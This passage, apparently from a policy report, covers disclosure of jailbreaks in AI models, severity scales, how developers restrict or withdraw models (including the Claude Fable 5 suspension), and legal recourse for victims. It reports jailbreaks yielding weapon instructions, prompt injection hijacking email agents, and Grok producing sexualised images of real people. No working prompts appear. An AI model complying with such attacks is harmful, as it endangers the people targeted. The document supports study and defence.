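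Anthropic's hacking programme also lets researchers send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. It is unclear whether the confidentiality agreements for the weapons programmes allow this. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models might therefore collect a bounty from one and be unable to warn the other.

Those agreements also make it hard to judge what the bounties have achieved, because the public cannot see how many serious jailbreaks participants found or how quickly the companies blocked them. The terms may also deter some experts. Comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 were mostly critical, although the commenters may never have intended to apply.

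Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google's products have feedback buttons, but users cannot describe a jailbreak method there or track their report. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

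Google's reason is that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a developer can often block a particular technique quickly without fixing the underlying weakness. But slow progress on that weakness is a poor reason to refuse information that would help block the technique.

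Fear of lawsuits, which can make companies less candid in incident reports, may also discourage them from answering researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this as a possible explanation for the silence but have no direct evidence for it. Ignoring researchers would be legally risky anyway, because the researcher keeps a copy of the email and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that acted on it.

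Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this debate because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but their recommendations are fairly modest. They would let developers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, as long as researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time.

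### How the industry scores severity

A developer that accepts reports has to decide which to deal with first. Software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a comparable scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), its three dimensions are how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy.

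An earlier draft shows how a scorer can turn such judgements into a rating. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July, and Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to develop it. It covers only hacking and has four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts abilities that their existing tools lack |
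| Breadth | The same technique works for many hacking tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker who knows the technique needs little skill or effort to use it |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The scorer starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, the lowest, which is for information only. Otherwise the scorer adds up all four scores and converts the total to a level, up to 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer may not then lower the level but may raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical weakness in widely used software.

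A severity score can change even if the model does not. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Publishing a technique can raise its score, because discoverability goes from zero when the technique is secret to the maximum when it is public.

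#### Two invented jailbreaks

Jailbreak A works on one company's model and gets it to find a type of software weakness that no other public model can find. The researcher who found it has kept it secret. Jailbreak B works on the leading models of five companies and on almost any topic, but the hacking advice it produces is no better than what free tools already offer. Somebody has posted this jailbreak online.

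On Anthropic's draft scale, flaw A scores high for capability gain, low for breadth, and zero for discoverability while it stays secret. The scorer could raise the final level if the model found a critical weakness in widely used software. Flaw B gets level 0 because it adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, however broad and easy it is.

A different scale reverses the order. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, publishes its formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. With simplified letters, the score is:

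10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3F + 0.3D)

V is the range of companies affected, M the range of models, F how easily the technique adapts to different subjects, and D how dangerous the answers are. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. A flaw with 0.2 for V, M and F and 1 for D scores 4.4, while a flaw with 1 for V, M and F and 0.4 for D scores 8.2.

Both results are valid, but they suit different decisions. 0DIN's formula gives higher scores to techniques that affect many products, which helps in deciding how many companies to warn. Anthropic's draft focuses on what an attacker gains, which is a better guide to how urgently a company should act. The draft's breadth axis counts hacking tasks and targets, not companies, so a coordinator would need to record separately whose models are vulnerable.

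### Whether a developer can understate the severity

Anthropic reviews reports about its own model under its hacking programme. The rule against lowering a level prevents one kind of manipulation, but a developer could still choose low scores for the individual axes. Capability gain matters most because a zero on that axis ends the process. For jailbreak A, the developer might argue that a rival's model could find the same weaknesses with enough help. If nobody outside the company can check that claim, a serious jailbreak could be scored as level 0.

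Developers have reasons to score flaws as less severe, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing and a high severity score could attract regulators' attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies often grade reports against criteria that researchers can't see. They report that developers have disputed the severity of FAR.AI's findings and set repair dates unilaterally, even though FAR.AI has good contacts.

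However, self-scoring does not always produce low scores. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale ("critical"), while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"). Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when the scores appeared, so it had less to lose from a high score. The case also shows that competent scorers can disagree considerably under a well-established system. Publishing both scores is important because it lets customers see the disagreement and ask about it.

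Jailbreak scores should be public in the same way, at least after the repair. The developer could publish the score on each axis and the tools it used as a baseline, but not the jailbreak itself, so that researchers could challenge a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include these cases in its published statistics. This would cost little and would embarrass companies that habitually dismissed serious reports.

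### Whether publication speeds repair or spreads attacks

Researchers who publish jailbreaks often say that companies act only under public pressure. SpaceXAI's silence makes this argument easy to understand. A private report also doesn't help other developers if the one that receives it keeps it secret.

But publishing a flaw doesn't guarantee a fix either. DeepSeek had not blocked the old public jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so anyone could have used it. FAR.AI's success against Grok with mostly public techniques suggests that old publications can keep helping attackers for a long time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with weapons and plan attacks.

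Nobody has compared repair times for a large number of published and unpublished jailbreaks, so these cases cannot settle the question. Software security is an imperfect guide. Anthropic notes that security experts have long believed responsible publication of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. One reason is that many defenders can respond, for example by installing a patch or switching off a feature. But only the company that runs a hosted model can block a jailbreak that works on it, and the exact wording is of little use to anyone else except attackers and researchers.

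Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary software flaw than jailbreaking is. A business that learns of a flaw in its email assistant can disconnect the assistant from its inboxes until the developer fixes it. Customers therefore have a stronger claim to early warning about prompt injections than about jailbreaks, although they need to know only which product is at risk, not how to write the malicious email.

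A sensible default would be for the researcher to report the flaw privately to every affected developer, then publish after a repair or a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. She would publish the affected versions, the severity and the time the repair took, but withhold working prompts. If the deadline passes without a repair, she would announce that the model remains vulnerable without describing the method. Attackers would learn that a weakness exists, but they could probably guess that already. Bounty programmes that require permanent silence forbid even this limited announcement.

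## Repairing, restricting or withdrawing a deployed model

Once a developer has confirmed a flaw and judged how serious it is, it may only need to block one account, or it may have to take the whole model offline. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins to describe five kinds of response when an AI model turns out to be dangerous after release: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, limiting what it can do, banning certain uses, and shutting it down.

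### The possible responses

The table runs roughly from the lightest response to the heaviest. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Response | How fast it works | What it costs honest users | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Minutes | Some lose access by mistake | Look for the same behaviour on new accounts |
| Update filters | Hours to weeks | The filter blocks more harmless requests | Rerun the attack with variations, and send ordinary requests too |
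| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | The model may refuse more or get worse at other tasks | Repeat all the safety and ability tests |
| Remove tools | Minutes to hours | Agents cannot finish jobs that need the tool | Check that the agent cannot reach the tool another way |
| Limit who has access | Hours if the provider already verifies users, otherwise weeks | People who cannot prove who they are lose the model | Try to get in with a false identity |
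| Return to an older version | Hours | Users lose improvements, and software built on the new version may break | Attack the older version as well |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everyone loses it | Check that no business partner still offers it |

Developers can combine these measures. If attackers are tricking an email agent into forwarding people's mail, the developer can immediately stop the agent from sending anything and spend the next month retraining it. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company cuts the number of prompts users can send per hour but exempts emergency services and energy companies. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the people misusing the model.

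Returning to an older version can be risky because it may have the same flaw or weaker safeguards. A developer that isn't sure whether its older versions are safe may have to withdraw several versions at once.

A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it is in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the sudden loss of a model could lead to deaths. They want developers to arrange fallback systems, state in customers' contracts that access may be restricted, and decide in advance who can order a shutdown.

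Later work puts more weight on deciding in advance. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls for preset thresholds and continuous logging, so that the developer knows when to act. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, want companies to commit to conditions for granting or revoking each kind of access for each group of users. For example, a company could promise to cut off the public's access to an agent's hacking tools within a day of confirming a universal jailbreak. Without such a promise, a company will be tempted to wait during a crisis, especially if its competitors are still selling.

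### How delay adds up

A simple model shows how much harm an attack can do before and after a repair:

harmful successes = (attempts per day × success rate × days until repair) + successes after the repair

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 200 attempts a day and 30% succeed, or 60 a day. The developer takes 40 days to detect the attack, 10 to triage it and 20 to fix it. Over those 70 days, the attackers succeed 4,200 times.

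| Change | Successes before the repair |
|---|---|
| None | 4,200 |
| Detection takes 20 days | 3,000 |
| Triage takes 5 days | 3,900 |
| The fix takes 10 days | 3,600 |
| A temporary restriction cuts the success rate to 10% while the developer works on the fix | 3,400 |

The temporary restriction prevents more harm than halving the time to a fix would, even though it leaves the flaw in place. This is a good reason to apply a crude restriction first and a careful fix later.

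If 3% of attempts still succeed after the repair, attackers will succeed six times a day, or about 2,200 times a year. At that rate, the repaired model would do as much harm in less than two years as the original flaw did.

Testing can speed up detection the most, because testers may find a flaw before any attacker does. Recourse can also help through complaints from victims. Disclosure can help when a company that has already met the same attack warns the others. It also speeds up triage, because reviewers know which version and safeguards were live. An authority that can order a repair by a set date makes it harder for a developer to delay it. Retesting then shows how many attacks still get through.

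The longest delay can come in detecting a problem or in repairing it. Anthropic took more than two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Microsoft heard about the Copilot flaw from researchers but took about four months to finish the repair.

#### Where the model is too simple

Attackers rarely make the same number of attempts every day. If a jailbreak spreads online, attempts might climb steadily from zero to 400 a day over the 70 days. The total would still be 4,200, but halving detection time would now cut it to about 2,100, because most of the attacks come late. Early detection therefore helps more against a technique that is spreading. The success rate may also rise above 3% as attackers adapt to the repair.

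Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. Sixty insulting poems a day matter less than one working plan for a biological weapon. If attackers can switch to a competitor's model, a repair also prevents fewer crimes than the formula implies.

The formula also ignores the effect on honest users. Suppose the new filter lowers the success rate from 30% to 3%, preventing 54 successes a day, but also blocks 0.1% of 10 million harmless requests. It blocks about 185 harmless requests for every success it prevents. That is justified if the successes are break-ins at hospitals, but probably not if they are rude jokes.

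### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. It had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive warned the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily.

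On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

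The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known.

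Accounts also differ on what prompted the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes it to suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Politico and Anthropic both point to Amazon's warning, which seems more likely to be the main cause, though officials may have had both concerns.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos to a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

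By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also flags more harmless coding requests. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the filter blocks, so honest users usually get a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Anthropic adds that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how the filter handles new ones.

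Anthropic can make such a filter stricter or looser by changing its "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again in September when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to test some models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. It also began work on the shared severity scale, because there was no agreed way to resolve disputes like this one.

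The withdrawal may have achieved little. Anthropic tested other models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have produced the same exploit with another model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and CAISI's reported agreement was about the safeguards, not this comparison. An outside body should have run the same test before the order went out.

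### When a government should be able to order a withdrawal

A company that earns money from a model should not be the only one able to withdraw it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, so each day with a model offline was expensive. A cautious company also loses customers to less cautious competitors, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, whereas a government can restrict all of them at once. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, though it says the June order did not follow a fair or transparent process.

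Speed is another argument for the power to suspend a model. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical questions later. This is persuasive when the possible harm is enormous. If a jailbreak might help someone start a pandemic, wrongly suspending the model for two weeks is much better than leaving it available for two weeks while those questions are debated.

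The argument is much weaker for Fable. Anthropic objected that every model in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that treated one as grounds for withdrawal could stop almost any release. The order also cut off people using the models for defence. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

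A government can also use this power to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability. These facts don't prove that the June order was a punishment, but outsiders have no good way to tell without a public standard.

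The legal basis was uncertain too. Export controls have traditionally covered goods and technology that leave the country or reach a foreigner, but a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented.

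#### Proposed laws

In July, members of Congress introduced two bills that would create a clearer power. The more detailed one, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", with much the same thresholds as in state law. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or ways of accessing it.

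Normally, the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. The government could not use any other existing law to restrict a model on these grounds, so it could not improvise another export order in response to an imminent catastrophic risk.

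Under the bill, however, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, so a government could repeat the episode under a provisional order without a judge looking at the evidence. The hearing does not fully solve this, because the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses would run it.

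*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary crossposted from the Canary Institute's blog, identifies a different weakness in the bill. The Secretary could act against any frontier developer but might not hear about an imminent catastrophe in time, because only the outside organisations that assess the very largest developers (about five companies) would have to alert the Secretary. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January.

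The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply with the order in the meantime. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it apparently would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, one of the events its sponsors cited.

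Neither bill gives officials much guidance on how to judge a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a standing process for doing so. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The government's response would depend on the rating, ranging from asking for a patch, through limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access.

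That sequence is right, and testing other models is the most important step. In June, such testing could have shown whether Fable gave attackers anything new. A government should be able to order a withdrawal if it has reproduced the jailbreak, found that the model adds a serious danger beyond that posed by tools attackers can already get, and concluded that no lighter restriction would contain that danger. In an emergency, the government could act before finishing these checks, but the order should then expire within days unless a court extends it.

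### Why open-weight models cannot be recalled

Most of the responses in the first table work only if the provider controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back downloaded copies and usually doesn't know who has them. In the exposure model, those copies have no repair date. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework for this reason. A closed model has the same problem once someone steals and shares its weights.

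Legal orders have similar limits. An order under the *FRONTIER Act* would by default cover modified versions of a model, including fine-tuned ones, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who runs a downloaded copy at home would probably not be bound, and no one would know where to send them the order.

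The best time to act is therefore before release. Kembery and Reed suggest that when the evidence is unclear, a developer could offer the model through a secure, closely monitored service for a sustained period before making it available for download. The developer could still withdraw the model during that period if something went wrong, although patient attackers could wait until they could download it.

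Testers should also try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model, since attackers will do the same. The developer can then assess whether the model would be safe enough to publish with no safeguards. If it would not be, a good score on jailbreak tests should not justify publishing it. Ordinary jailbreak tests are still worth running, as DeepSeek's case showed, because many people will use the model as published.

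Sites that host open-weight models can take down a dangerous one, along with altered versions that advertise their lack of safeguards. This makes the model harder to find and stops some casual misuse, but anyone with a copy can upload it again elsewhere. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have more power because they can add filters and block accounts, as the provider of a closed model can.

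The remaining option is to protect the people and systems that attackers are likely to target. CNAS recommends that if a jailbreak makes hacking easier, the government should help strengthen the systems at risk. As long as open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly half a year on cyber tasks, defenders such as hospitals may have about that long to find and patch the weaknesses that a closed model can already exploit.

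Defenders can also study the open model. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to break through the filters of a stronger closed one. The closed model's developer withdraws the model, uses a copy of the leaked one to train better filters, and then restores service.

This kind of protection works better for computer systems than for people. A hospital can patch its servers against a known attack, but there is no similar fix for a lonely pensioner who receives affectionate messages from a scammer. Her bank may be able to delay a suspicious transfer. If it doesn't, she will have to try to get the money back.

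## Complaints, compensation and appeals for people harmed

To get her money back, a pensioner defrauded by a scammer has to find out who took it, prove what happened and find somebody who can pay. If the scammer used a language model, this is harder, because the best evidence may be in his account with the model's provider, a company she has never dealt with.

### Who needs recourse

Attacks, and the safeguards against them, can leave many kinds of people needing help. A fraudster may hijack a shopper's agent and take her card details. A scammer may cheat someone who has never used the model, or a stranger may turn her photograph into a sexual image. An intruder may use a model to break into a company's servers. An honest user may lose her account because a safeguard wrongly flagged her as an attacker.

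| Person harmed | How they find out | Where the evidence is | What stops the harm | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with a hijacked agent | A bank statement, or a puzzled friend | The agent's logs, and the page or email that held the instruction | Disconnecting the agent and cancelling the card | The bank or the agent's provider |
| Person defrauded or depicted | The money is gone, or someone shows them the image | The attacker's conversations with the model | Freezing the payment or removing the image | The attacker, if anyone can find him |
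| Company broken into | Its security staff notice | Its own logs and the model provider's | Closing the way in | Its insurer |
| Locked-out user | A message at login | The provider's record of why it acted | An appeal | Usually nobody |

The person defrauded or depicted is usually in the worst position, because she has no contract with the model's provider and may not know which provider to ask. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days and she finds a lawyer after 60, the logs are gone unless the police or a court has already told the provider to keep them.

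### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to claim compensation for defective software. It applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, what they will probably connect it to, and any relevant cybersecurity requirements.

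Suppose an email assistant reads a stranger's calendar invitation, follows an instruction hidden in it and deletes a family's photographs. The family has neither the full logs nor the developer's test results. If the family's claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not disclose it, the court must presume under Article 10 that the assistant was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

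The developer will probably blame the stranger, but under Article 13 its liability stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. The dispute would then be about whether the assistant was defective at all. The family's own carelessness, such as ignoring a clear warning, could still reduce their compensation.

The developer might also argue that the weakness appeared only after release. Article 11 normally excuses a manufacturer in that situation, but not if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that is within the manufacturer's control. A company that hosts its own model keeps that control for as long as it runs the model.

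A better defence is that nobody could have discovered the flaw, given the state of scientific knowledge. This could protect a developer from liability for harm caused by a new kind of attack. But the test includes knowledge that emerges while the developer still controls the product, so the defence should be little help if a jailbreak has been public for months. Member states may also remove this defence in some circumstances.

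These rules are generous to claimants but cover surprisingly few attacks, because Article 6 recognises only some kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used professionally, such as the family's photographs. Stolen money is not covered, so the shopper and the pensioner probably cannot use the directive to recover it. A woman in a fake sexual image would need a medically recognised injury to claim. The company that suffered the break-in has no claim, because the directive covers only harm to natural persons. The loss of an account is not covered either. All these victims may still have claims under national law.

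Models already on the market remain covered by the previous directive, from 1985. Lawyers will almost certainly dispute whether a major update makes an existing chatbot a new product. The new rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could include an open-weight model that a hobbyist has altered and put online.

### Complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides for complaints and explanations, but not for compensation. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy.

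Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. This could help a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool that someone had manipulated. Article 86 does not help the pensioner, because the scammer was not making an official decision about her.

Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", meaning companies that build a model into their own systems, have the right to complain to the AI Office about providers of general-purpose models. A clinic that sells a chatbot based on someone else's model could qualify, but a patient harmed by that chatbot could not, even though she may be the first to know that something has gone wrong.

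### Whether the attacker's act relieves the developer

US victims mostly rely on older law. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed her a duty of care and harmed her by breaching it. In a product claim, she argues that the model's design was defective. The company can respond to either claim by arguing that someone else's crime caused the harm.

Someone else's deliberate crime often breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. The main exception is a crime the defendant should have guarded against. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may be liable for a burglary, because locks are meant to prevent burglary.

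Victims can argue that a jailbreak is just as foreseeable. Developers test for jailbreaks, pay people to find them and publish reports about criminals who use their models. OpenAI considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type. On this view, deliberate misuse can't excuse a bad safeguard, because safeguards exist to stop such misuse.

Developers can answer that knowing some users are criminals is different from knowing what a particular user will do. OpenAI is making this argument in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim replied that free speech does not protect OpenAI either (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

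#### The Tumbler Ridge cases

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police but decided against it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and deaths, including 30 new ones about this attack, as Dupré reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026).

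Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. In papers that became public on 7 December, it argues that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests over 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help.

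Both sides can use those figures, which suggest that the safeguards often worked but also that OpenAI's systems recorded many warnings. Because most alarms are false, a general duty to report them to the police could send officers to the homes of many harmless people, such as crime novelists. That concern is weaker here because OpenAI's staff had already reviewed and banned the account.

#### What courts have decided

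The closest verdict concerns a social network. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury held Meta liable for failing to implement sufficient safeguards against sexual predators, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*. Meta was liable even though the predators acted deliberately. But a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and a social network that introduces predators to children differs from a model that answers a criminal's questions.

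Another possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. In November 2025, a California judge again refused to let social media companies use it to avoid trial over harm to young users, as Atkins reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025). The defence should apply even less well to AI models, because the model itself writes the answer or makes the image.

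In 2025, a federal judge also denied almost all of the motions to dismiss a mother's chatbot suit against Character.AI and Google, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supported her. The case involved no attacker, so it does not show whether a jailbreak would relieve a developer of liability.

The fairest rule would make a developer's liability depend on the quality of its safeguards. A developer whose model takes experts hours to jailbreak, and which fixes flaws quickly, would have a much better defence than one that leaves an old public jailbreak unfixed, as DeepSeek did. To apply this rule, courts would need test results and repair dates, which developers now publish only in part.

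### The Grok images

In late December 2025, the social network X gave its users an image editor that ran on Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Both companies now belong to SpaceX. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and tell Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result. Many users told it to undress the people in the photos.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had made. It estimated that between 29 December and 8 January, people used Grok to create and post about 3 million sexualised images on X, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. These figures appear in a complaint that Silverman describes in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026). The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance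 alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, but even the low end would be about 18,000 images.

#### Attack or ordinary use

SpaceX says the people responsible deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Oregon, which is suing the company, alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters and red-teaming before release, and that the company did not properly monitor how users got past its restrictions. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing children in another case, alleges that Grok's instructions were to assume "good intent" when users mentioned words like "teenage".

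If Grok undressed people in images when users simply asked, SpaceX can hardly blame attackers for defeating its safeguards. Some users probably did need a jailbreak, especially after the company tightened those safeguards. A court may therefore have to examine which requests Grok would fulfil on the day someone made a particular image.

#### What victims could do

Hendrix (2026) reports that a woman posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini. She found out quickly because the altered image was public, but someone whose abuser kept such an image private might never know about it.

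Reporting an image did not always remove it. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, says that Grok removed her hijab and put her in lingerie. According to the summary of her complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), X first hid the images from her but not from anyone else. About nine days later, police advised her to make her account private. She says that by late March the company had removed or hidden only some of the images. Her allegations are unproven, but the campaign group found that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children it had identified were still accessible a week or more later.

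Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, says that her public and private requests to remove the images also failed (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). When she sued, xAI argued that by asking Grok to delete the images, she had accepted its terms of service, which require disputes to be heard in a Texas court (*Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*). If courts accept that argument, victims who take the quickest route and ask Grok for help could lose the right to sue near home.

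#### How the company responded

On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The same day, X announced measures to stop the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Oregon alleges that later tests still produced sexualised images in some circumstances. Virginia makes the same allegation about an earlier restriction that limited some image features to paying users, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026).

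Apple also put pressure on the company by privately threatening in January to pull the app from its store, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and SpaceX later told investors that it had already lost access to some markets because of such inquiries, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported.

In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Suing abusers may deter some of them, but it also supports the company's position that users are to blame.

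#### The lawsuits so far

The first class action, filed in California on 23 January, includes claims of negligence and defective design. Much of the dispute since then has been procedural. In July, a judge let the women keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Kim reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026). In September, a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

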